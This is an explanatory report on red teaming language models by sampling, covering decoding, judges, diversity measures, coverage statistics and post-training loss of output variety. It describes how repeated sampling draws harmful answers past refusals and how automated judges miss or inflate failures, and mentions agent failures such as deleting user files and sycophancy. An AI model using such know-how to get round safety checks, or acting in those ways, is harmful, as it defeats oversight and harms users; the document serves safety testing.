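# Why drawing more samples from the same model stops surfacing new failure modes

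## What does it mean to search for failures by sampling a model?

Red teaming is the search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, a failure might be working instructions for a weapon, an invented fact or a deleted database. Developers want to find these before users do. Nobody can read every text a model might produce, so developers sample. They have a language model write thousands of test prompts, or give the model under test the same prompt thousands of times, and then check the results. Such a search tends to find new failures quickly at first, but after a while most new samples repeat failures the testers already know, even though others remain.

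### Drawing text from a model

Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts. Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), a course lecture, also describes models as assigning probabilities to sequences of words and generating text by sampling possible next words.

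A sample is one draw from that distribution. The software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, gets new probabilities from the model and repeats until the text ends. Each new sample starts over with no record of earlier ones, so if a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, the thousandth draw is as likely to be that answer as the first.

Developers can reshape the probabilities before each draw. The main control is the temperature, *T*. The model first computes a raw score *z* for each token *v*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

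$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(z_w/T)}$$

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at *T* = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At *T* = 0.5 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at *T* = 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Lowering the temperature makes rare outputs rarer. As *T* approaches zero, the software always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) puts the usual default settings between 0.6 and 1.0.

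Many systems also apply a cutoff that drops unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's, so the cutoff is lower when the top token is less likely, which *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) gives as the idea behind the rule. In the example at *T* = 1, top-p with *p* = 0.9 drops the third token because the first two already add up to 0.91. Min-p with a fraction of one tenth keeps it because 0.09 is more than a tenth of 0.67. A dropped token has probability zero at that step, so no number of samples with that cutoff will produce a text with the token in that position.

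The probabilities themselves come from training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and the result is a base model. Post-training then makes the base model into an assistant, usually in stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example answers.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to such labels and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on the pairs directly.
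- Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that a program checks, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

The "Think" version of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). Post-trained models tend to give less varied outputs than their base models, and testers nearly always use post-trained models.

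### Generator, target and judge

The standard arrangement for automated red teaming comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022). One language model writes test prompts, and a second answers them. A classifier then reads each prompt with its answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. In this report, the first model is the generator, the second is the target, and whatever decides what counts as a failure, such as the classifier, is the judge. Perez and colleagues wanted prompts in ordinary, well-formed language, because those resemble what users type, and they wanted them diverse, so that the tests would catch different kinds of failure.

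A search can also sample the target's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0 to each of 313 harmful requests, with no tricks added to get round the model's refusals. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. In this set-up the target generates the tests itself, because each new answer to the same prompt is a test.

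Sampling more answers to a fixed prompt only explores what the target does with that prompt, so it can't find a failure that needs a different one. Sampling one answer to each of many prompts will mostly miss a failure that the target produces once in a thousand tries. Testers often do some of both, say 500 prompts with 20 answers each, and then a lack of new failures could be due to the choice of prompts or to the number of answers per prompt.

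The results of a red-teaming run also depend on the judge. They are usually summarized as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge marks as producing a failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found four common kinds of judge: lists of refusal phrases (any answer without one counts as a success), trained safety classifiers, language models that follow a grading prompt, and people. They then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers. All eight agreed that 918 were not successful attacks and that 10 were. They disagreed on the other 112, which included most of the answers that a human annotator had marked as harmful (39 of 48).

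Repeated sampling can amplify a judge's errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. The share of requests with at least one answer judged successful was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three automated judges scored the answers. Because one accepted answer is enough for a request to count as a success, the judge has 100 chances per request to make that mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, with independent errors, would count about 63% of requests as successes even if every answer were harmless.

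### Failing outputs and failure modes

Even a perfect judge only says whether an output fails. It doesn't say whether the failure is a new one.

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 failing outputs from a coding assistant and sorts them by cause. In 620 of them, the assistant writes a password into a log file. In 210 it deletes files the user wanted to keep, and in 110 it installs a package without checking where it came from. The remaining 60 fall into nine more kinds, a few of which appear only once. The tester has found 12 failure modes, or kinds of failure that share a cause or pattern. If the next 100 failing outputs follow the same proportions, about 62 will involve passwords in log files. The attack success rate would be the same if all 1,000 failures had been passwords in log files. Yet 66 of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed report an attack success rate, and only 11 evaluate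 how varied the attacks are.

Real collections can be about this lopsided. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a competition for AI agents that do industrial maintenance tasks. It clusters 999 differently worded failure labels, which reduce to a small set of core categories. Most clusters contain one to three labels, and a few large ones contain the most common failures, mainly agents that never finished the task.

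The number of failure modes testers count depends partly on how they group failures. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures that share an error mechanism. The grouping must reflect how the model fails, which may have little to do with the subject of the prompt. For example, if a model gets law and chemistry questions wrong because it misreads negations, those errors belong to one failure mode. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) allows testers to use a fixed list of categories or a similarity threshold, but also offers a more practical rule, which counts a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. Under that rule, a password in a log file and a password in an error message are one failure mode only if the same filter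 stops both. Whichever rule testers choose, they have to decide whether each output fails and whether it fails in a way they have not seen before.

### Measuring variety

Sorting failures by cause is slow, so researchers usually measure how varied the texts are and hope to learn something about the failures from that. They can measure this variety in several ways.

The methods that take the least compute count word sequences, so they measure only variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and a set of texts with many distinct n-grams for its length has little repetition. Red-teaming papers often use Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text's n-grams overlap with those of the other texts, so a lower score means more variety.

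To compare texts by meaning, researchers use an encoder model that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the mean embedding distance is the average over all pairs. It is near 0 when all the texts mean the same thing and near 1 when they have little in common.

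The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of diversity in ecology, puts variety on a more readable scale. It starts from a table of similarities between all *n* texts, divides the table by *n*, and takes its eigenvalues *λ*, which add up to 1:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 when all the texts are identical and *n* when all *n* are unrelated, so it measures the effective number of different texts. If five of ten answers are copies of one text and the other five are copies of an unrelated text, the score is 2.

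Now suppose nine of the ten answers are identical and the tenth is unrelated. There are still two kinds of answer, but the Vendi Score falls to about 1.4, and the mean embedding distance falls from 0.56 to 0.20. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). Scores like these mix the three, so they fall when balance falls, even if variety stays the same. Someone looking for new failure modes cares mostly about variety and wants to find the tenth answer, even though it adds little to either score. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures and found that mean pairwise distance, the most popular, did worse than several alternatives on all three components.

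Another approach is to count only answers that differ in a way that matters. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. On this measure, both sets of ten answers above score 2. The weak point is deciding which answers are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to do this on 1,000 pairs they had labelled by hand, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of the pairs held back for testing.

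Whether a model's samples appear more or less varied can depend on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 write 16 stories for each prompt. Between the base model and the finished Think model, the score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model's stories were much more alike, but a tester who looked only at their wording, which was far more varied, would have concluded that variety had gone up.

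Embeddings don't settle the matter either, because variety in text, even in its meaning, is only a proxy for variety in failures. Five hundred prompts on five hundred subjects may all use the same trick, such as claiming to be a teacher preparing a lesson, and so expose one failure mode, while two nearly identical prompts may expose two. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that rewarding an attack generator for distance between embeddings does not necessarily produce different styles of attack or categories of risk. Huang and colleagues found that embeddings of the prompts alone grouped failures by topic, so they added a description of each error to the text before embedding it.

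Variety is still somewhat useful as a stand-in for the number of distinct failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), which studied neural networks in general, found that one measure of how spread out the test inputs are correlated with the number of distinct faults they exposed. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) compared 24 combinations of model and settings on five tasks where a program can check how many different useful results a set of outputs contains. The task that was about the closest to red teaming was to write test inputs that expose bugs in faulty programs. On that task, the five combinations with the most varied outputs exposed a share of bug classes that was, on average, only 3.2% below that of the best combination. On another task, repairing security holes in software,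 the five combinations with the most varied outputs fell 25% short and included none of the five best.

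## How many new failures should more samples find?

New finds dry up even when the generator has lost no variety at all. Suppose its draws are independent, so that each draw has the same chance of exposing a given failure mode as the one before. If that chance is $p_i$ for mode *i*, one draw misses the mode with probability $1-p_i$, and *n* draws in a row all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. One minus that is the chance that the tester has found the mode by then. Adding up these chances over all the modes gives the expected number found:

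$$E[\text{modes found}] = \sum_i \left(1-(1-p_i)^n\right)$$

Take a target with ten failure modes. One turns up in 10% of draws, two in 1% each, three in 0.1% each and four in 0.001% each. If every failing output shows just one mode, the tester can expect the following:

| Draws | Failing outputs | Modes found | Chance that the next draw shows a new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 5.6% |
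| 100 | 12 | 2.6 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 123 | 4.9 | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 1,230 | 6.4 | 0.004% |
| 100,000 | 12,300 | 8.5 | 0.0015% |

The attack success rate is about 12% in every row, so a tester who tracks only that number won't notice that the search has slowed. After 10,000 draws, a tester who has found the six most common modes has about 1,230 failing outputs to read and should expect to need another 25,000 draws to find a seventh. Finding a particular mode with 95% probability takes about $3/p$ draws, which is 30 for the most common mode here and 300,000 for any one of the rarest.

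But each tenfold increase in draws still adds between 1.4 and 2.4 modes. A plot of modes found against draws looks flat after the first few thousand draws, but with draws on a logarithmic scale it is close to a straight line until the modes run out.

### Three reasons for a flat curve

When a run of samples turns up no new failure modes, the remaining modes may be rare, this generator may have practically no chance of producing them, or the samples may contain them without the judge counting them.

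In the example, failures are missed only because they are rare, so more draws would find them, but the number needed can be very large. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 rollouts (complete runs of a model on a task) typically produce no failures. A tester can't determine from a count of zero how rare a failure is. A failure that occurs once in 700 runs would still be absent from a test of 2,000 runs about 6% of the time. Measuring the failure rates in that study by brute force took roughly 350,000 rollouts.

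Drawing more samples doesn't help when the generator has practically no chance of hitting a failure mode. A cutoff such as top-p can make the probability exactly zero, but even without one it can be too small for any realistic number of samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming-contest problems. All eight models in the Pythia family solved none of them, while Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 7.1%. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data had too little code in it. They point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every text some probability would eventually solve every problem, but testers can only draw so many. Someone who had sampled only Pythia would have found no solutions and might have concluded that the problems were unsolvable. Anything that narrows a generator's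 output can make some rare failure modes practically unreachable, and the tester then needs a different generator or different prompts to find them.

The judge can also flatten the curve. Suppose the judge in the example files the three 0.1% modes under the 10% mode because the outputs look alike. The tester then counts 3.0 modes after 1,000 draws and 3.4 after 10,000, instead of the 4.9 and 6.4 they would have counted if the judge had separated those modes. If the judge never labels some mode as a failure, no number of draws will add it to the list. Li and colleagues derive a statistical upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure, but they have to assume that every true failure has some minimum chance of being checked by a reliable labeller. The bound no longer holds if a judge systematically misses a kind of failure and nobody audits it.

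A judge can also split failures into too many types, and then the curve never flattens. Li and colleagues simulate a system that fails in 5% of sessions and count every failure as new, as would happen with a similarity threshold so strict that no two failures match. The chance of a "new" failure in each session stays at 5% however long the test runs.

### Coverage when failure rates are widely spread

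Coverage is the share of problems, prompts or failure modes that *n* samples hit at least once. Most of the evidence on how it grows comes from tasks where a hit is a correct answer. Brown and colleagues found that coverage kept growing as the number of samples increased by four orders of magnitude. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of a set of competition maths problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.44% in 10,000. The much weaker Pythia-160M went from 0.27% in one attempt to 57% in 10,000. On real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% in one attempt to 56% in 250.

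These curves rise surprisingly slowly. If a model solves a problem with probability *θ* per attempt, the chance that it still hasn't done so after *n* attempts is $(1-\theta)^n$, which shrinks exponentially. The average of this chance over many problems shrank much more slowly, roughly as a power of *n*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that, across 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests, the curve for each item was exponential, while the average over items followed a power law for most models. The average shrinks slowly because a small share of items have extremely low success rates, and these account for nearly all the remaining failures once the model has succeeded on the easy items.

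Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the power law in a few lines. Let the rate *θ* vary from prompt to prompt according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. The chance that a randomly chosen prompt has had no hit in *n* draws is the average of $(1-\theta)^n$ over that distribution. Multiplying the density by $(1-\theta)^n$ only raises the second exponent by *n*, so the integral is another beta function, *B*:

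$$\Pr(\text{no hit in } n) = \frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, n^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for large } n$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. We can also see roughly why the exponent is *α*. After *n* draws, the prompts still without a hit are mostly those with rates below about $1/n$. Near zero, the share of prompts with a rate below *x* is proportional to $x^\alpha$, so setting $x = 1/n$ gives $n^{-\alpha}$.

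The spread of failure rates across prompts matters a lot. The table compares a set of prompts that all fail 10% of the time with a set whose failure rates also average 10% but follow a Beta distribution with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 4.5.

| Draws per prompt | No failure yet, all rates 10% | No failure yet, rates spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 6.5% |
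| 10,000 | practically none | 2.1% |

With equal rates, seven more draws are enough to halve the share of prompts without a failure. With spread-out rates, halving it requires multiplying the total number of draws by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is four here. The same algebra applies to a list of failure modes, with $p_i$ in place of *θ*, if their probabilities are spread in a similar way. If a share $\pi_0$ of the items has a rate of exactly zero, coverage levels off at $1-\pi_0$. Bay and Yearick call these zero-rate items a hard core.

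*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reaches the same law for repeated attack attempts, with *α* again setting how fast the risk grows. But the law holds only if enough items have rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the distribution of rates itself follows a power law near zero. The distribution for Llama 3 8B Instruct lacked that power-law tail. Attackers succeeded on all 159 requests within the budget, and the model's attack success curve rose faster than any power law.

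A short test can also suggest the wrong curve for the miss rate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a miss rate that is the sum of two terms, a large one that shrinks fast and a small one that shrinks slowly. With a small budget, the tester sees only the fast-shrinking term, fits a line to it and expects the remaining misses to disappear much sooner than they will.

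### The correlation ceiling

Ten people from one household tell a pollster less about a city than ten strangers would, because members of a household tend to be alike. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, and Bay and Yearick apply the same correction to repeated sampling from a model. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem, when the problem is itself a random pick from a benchmark. If the average success rate is *s*, the variance of the success fraction over *n* attempts is

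$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent attempts would give only the part before the bracket, so the *n* attempts are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ and stops. With *ρ* = 0.1, a thousand attempts at one problem are worth 9.9 independent observations and a million are worth 10.

Bay and Yearick measured *ρ* between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on two sets of maths problems, using logs that Brown and colleagues released. By that measure, 10,000 attempts at a problem are equivalent to about two independent ones. This does not necessarily mean that red teamers who sample a prompt thousands of times are wasting nearly all of their money.

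That conclusion comes from confusing two quantities. The ceiling applies to estimates of an average rate, such as the share of correct answers across a benchmark. Ten thousand answers to one prompt give a very precise estimate of the rate for that prompt. But other prompts have different rates, so the average across all prompts stays almost as uncertain as before unless more prompts are added.

The correlation comes from these differences between prompts and hardly at all from dependence between draws. Bay and Yearick checked this on another set of logs, in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. The correlation remaining within a single problem was about 0.0007, so repeated answers to one prompt behave almost exactly like independent draws at that prompt's own rate.

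Discovering a failure takes only one hit, and the chance of at least one hit rises with every draw unless the failure rate is zero. The spread-out prompts in the table above have *ρ* = 1/6, so their effective sample size can't exceed six. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws per prompt raises it only from 5.7 to 6.0, but cuts the share of prompts without a failure from 20% to 2.1%. A wide spread of rates does slow discovery, as the two columns of that table show, but only items with a failure rate of zero put a ceiling on it.

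The harm in the paper's title comes from a different use of samples, in which a system gives the most common answer among them. In the logs with 256 answers per problem, the answers were concentrated enough to count as only about 13 different ones. The most common answer was right on about 45% of problems after about 64 samples, and more samples changed that little. At least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of problems. Red teamers have a judge check every answer instead of taking a vote, so the relevant figure for them is the share of problems with at least one right answer, which rises with more samples, provided the judge recognises failures.

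### More attempts at a known failure

Safety tests show the same pattern, as in Angell and colleagues' 10,000 draws per harmful request. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) separates the two relevant numbers particularly well. It tested a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 5,694 prompts, first with 5 answers per prompt and then, in an independent run, with 150.

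| | Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | Prompts that failed, 5 per prompt | Prompts that failed, 150 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |

The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, since drawing thirty times as many samples only measures the same average more precisely. But the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe answer doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Of the prompts that had looked safe after five answers, 16% failed in the longer run for Qwen and 3.8% for Gemma, so plain repetition was clearly still finding new failures. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sampling that favours varied answers can find more unsafe ones than plain repetition.

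Developers have begun to publish both kinds of number. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the share of single attack attempts that succeeded and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt did. Single attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. In biology and chemistry, at least one attempt succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios, but in the other domains a persistent automated search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios. That search bases each new attempt on earlier ones, so its results combine the effects of more attempts and better attempts.

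Drawing more prompts from an unchanged generator also keeps turning up riskier ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had one model write 100,000 queries on each of several dangerous subjects, all from the same instruction and at temperature 1. They estimated each query's probability of drawing a harmful response from the target model. Many queries had a small but nonzero probability, and the highest probability grew with the number of queries, regularly enough to forecast. Using 900 queries, the researchers predicted the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts. A tester who stopped at 900 would have missed the most effective queries.

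These results are good evidence against stopping early because the attack success rate has settled, but much weaker evidence that more samples reveal new failure modes. Each study fixes in advance what counts as a failure, then counts the prompts or scenarios on which it happened. In the longer run, 790 Qwen prompts that had looked safe failed. That count would be the same whether they failed in dozens of different ways or all failed because the model occasionally, at random, doesn't refuse.

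### Counting distinct failures as the sample grows

Very few studies plot the number of distinct failures against sample size. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They collected 3,211 failed runs, in which several models debated a question and reached a wrong answer, and labelled each run with every kind of failure it showed. A random sample of 50 runs contained, on average, 80.8% of the 26 fine-grained labels. The average rose to 91.9% with 200 runs, 95.4% with 500 and 99.2% with 2,000.

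This is roughly what the formula at the start of this section predicts. With the published count for each label, it gives 83% after 50 runs and 91% after 200. The last few percentage points take so many runs because some labels are very rare. Agents dogmatically refused to revise their answers in five of 3,211 runs, and the label for sycophancy, or deferring to others without independent judgement, fits only one.

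The curve has to reach 100%, however, because Pitre and colleagues built their list of labels from the same runs, so the list leaves out any kind of failure that never occurred in them. When people described the errors in 200 of the runs without seeing the labels, 93.4% of those errors matched a fine-grained label, so the list was not quite complete even for those runs. The data also combine several models and many set-ups, and the horizontal axis counts only failed runs, although a tester would have had to run the successful ones too.

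The result is very different with a finer list of failures. Li and colleagues sorted the failures in a collection of real coding-agent sessions into 538 categories, then drew sessions from the collection at random. The chance that the next session would show an unseen category started at about 0.15 and was still only somewhat below 0.1 after about 3,000 sessions. The 538 categories came from at most 1,033 failed sessions, an average of fewer than two per category. Because so many categories occur only once or twice, new ones are bound to keep appearing. Coding agents may fail in more ways than debating models do, but much of the difference probably comes from how finely the researchers divided the failures.

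Software security has a firmer way to decide what is new, since two crashes with the same underlying bug count as one. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) plots unique bugs against the budget for seven models that search for flaws. The most successful model made 13,283 test runs, which produced 431 crashes and 116 unique bugs, or about 27 for every 100 crashes. Across 84 searches, the number of different functions a model inspected had almost no correlation with the number of unique bugs it found (−0.04). These models choose what to try next, so their draws are not independent and the simple formula doesn't apply.

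*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which generates attacks on AI agents, does not use a fixed sampler either. Its generator is regularly told which combinations of risk and attack strategy have few attacks so far and instructed to fill them. The researchers added this guidance because the generator otherwise tended to return to a few familiar combinations. Within the first 500 successful attacks, the guided system had covered more than 95 of the 108 combinations in one type of test and more than 65 in the other, and the number kept rising. The researchers' coverage curve therefore shows what steering can achieve, and it counts kinds of attack, which may or may not correspond to different weaknesses in the target.

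No published study seems to plot the number of failure modes found in a single target against the number of samples drawn from a single unsteered generator. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that within one field of use, the number of recurring failure modes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures sampled, so each doubling of the sample would add at most a roughly constant number of modes. The ten-mode example behaves much like this over most of its range. However, the paper's evidence consists of the final totals from existing lists of errors, with one point per list. The paper also describes the missing experiment, which is to take subsamples of different sizes from one deployment and count the modes in each.

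## How much variety do models lose in post-training?

The arithmetic so far uses fixed probabilities for the generator, but post-training can change them a lot. If it cuts the chance of generating some unusual kind of test prompt from 1% to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 draws instead of 300 for a 95% chance of seeing one. It therefore matters how much narrower a finished model is than its base model, and which stage of training narrowed it.

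*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) provides some of the earliest careful evidence. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarised Reddit posts, one trained with SFT only and the other with SFT and then RLHF. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike, both in wording (distinct n-grams) and in meaning (embedding distance). There was no real difference on a third measure, which uses a classifier to check how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other.

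Kirk and colleagues also took one summary of each post and measured how varied those were. The RLHF model still scored lower, but by much less. So a generator that receives the same instruction thousands of times probably loses more variety to RLHF than one that receives a new instruction each time. They also tried raising the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model moves away from its SFT version. This reduced the variety of summaries of the same post even further.

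The researchers did not measure the base model, so their results show how much variety RLHF removes after SFT, but not how much SFT had already removed. The results also come from summarisation, and on general instructions the researchers saw no meaningful differences, possibly because their measures suit short texts and the answers were long.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it: Meta's Instruct model and three stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model gave fairly evenly spread answers, with 7 slightly more common than the rest. The post-trained models answered 7 far more often than any other number, and Meta's Instruct model did so most of the time.

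In another test, each model played hide-and-seek by choosing one of seven hiding places, and a program with access to the model's probabilities always searched the most likely one. The share of rounds a model lost therefore roughly equals the average probability it gave to its top choice. A model that chose all seven places with equal probability would lose 14% of rounds.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rounds lost, 8B model | Rounds lost, 70B model |
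|---|---|---|
| Base | 33% | 25% |
| Tulu after SFT | 59% | 47% |
| Tulu after SFT and DPO | 75% | 65% |
| Tulu after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 78% | 67% |
| Meta's Instruct | 57% | 69% |

SFT reduced variety the most, DPO reduced it somewhat less, and reinforcement learning caused very little further loss. Hide-and-seek is very different from writing attack prompts, but it measures how much probability a model puts on its most likely option when several are equally good.

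West and Potts also ran four small poetry contests between the 70B base model and two of its post-trained versions. Human raters picked a base-model poem as the most original in all four, but never as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and practically not at all with originality (−0.08).

Other researchers have blamed the loss of variety on different stages, including DPO for stories and SFT for reasoning problems. They may disagree partly because they measured different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

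### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The developers of Olmo 3 released its training data and a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can see at which stage variety disappears. In April 2026 Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, three come from the Think line and three come from the Instruct line. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

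The Think and Instruct lines differ mainly in their data. All of Think's SFT answers come from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT set has about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and omits the written reasoning.

The researchers gave each copy 15 tasks covering summaries, code, maths and factual questions, general instructions, stories and contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts. They drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, removed any reasoning, and scored the final answers with four measures: distinct n-grams, mean embedding distance, the Vendi Score and a contradiction classifier like the one Kirk and colleagues used. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

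| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's 38% loss is a net figure, because its SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%. Training on the broader data then raised the average from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Some of that recovery may come from retraining a narrowed model on almost any other data, so it isn't clear how much of it is due to the broader sources.

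DPO removed about a tenth of the variety Think had left and more than a third of what Instruct had left. Karouzos and colleagues explain the difference by noting that Think had little variety to lose by then, although the two lines also used different preference pairs. Both lines ended up with about the same amount of variety, so in this study the SFT data was associated with when variety disappeared but made little difference to how much remained.

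Reinforcement learning's average effects are small, but some of its individual effects are large. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's mean embedding distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078. That cut equals 37% of the base model's level, far more than the Instruct model lost to reinforcement learning on any other task.

The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, may have kept 93% of the base model's variety partly because training changed them so little. They were much less capable than the finished models. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, against 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think, and a judge model rated their stories about as highly as the base model's. Skipping SFT and DPO didn't prevent a large loss of variety where the reward did change behaviour. On a set of everyday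 instructions, the version trained on general rewards kept only about half of the base model's variety.

### How few different outputs are left

The Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of different outputs among the 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 on average across all tasks.

| Task | Base | Think, final | Instruct, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
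| Summaries of Reddit posts | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Even the base model's 16 outputs counted as only three or four different ones on average. Variety dropped most on stories, where the base model had the most. Writing test prompts for red teaming is more like writing stories than doing arithmetic, so a post-trained generator probably loses more variety than average. But the finished models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, and a generator's prompts need to be effective as well as varied.

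The contradiction classifier's score again changed much less. On contested topics it was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct, where a score above 1 means that the answers contradict each other more than they agree. The Think model's answers were much more alike in subject and phrasing than the base model's, but they contradicted each other about as often. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

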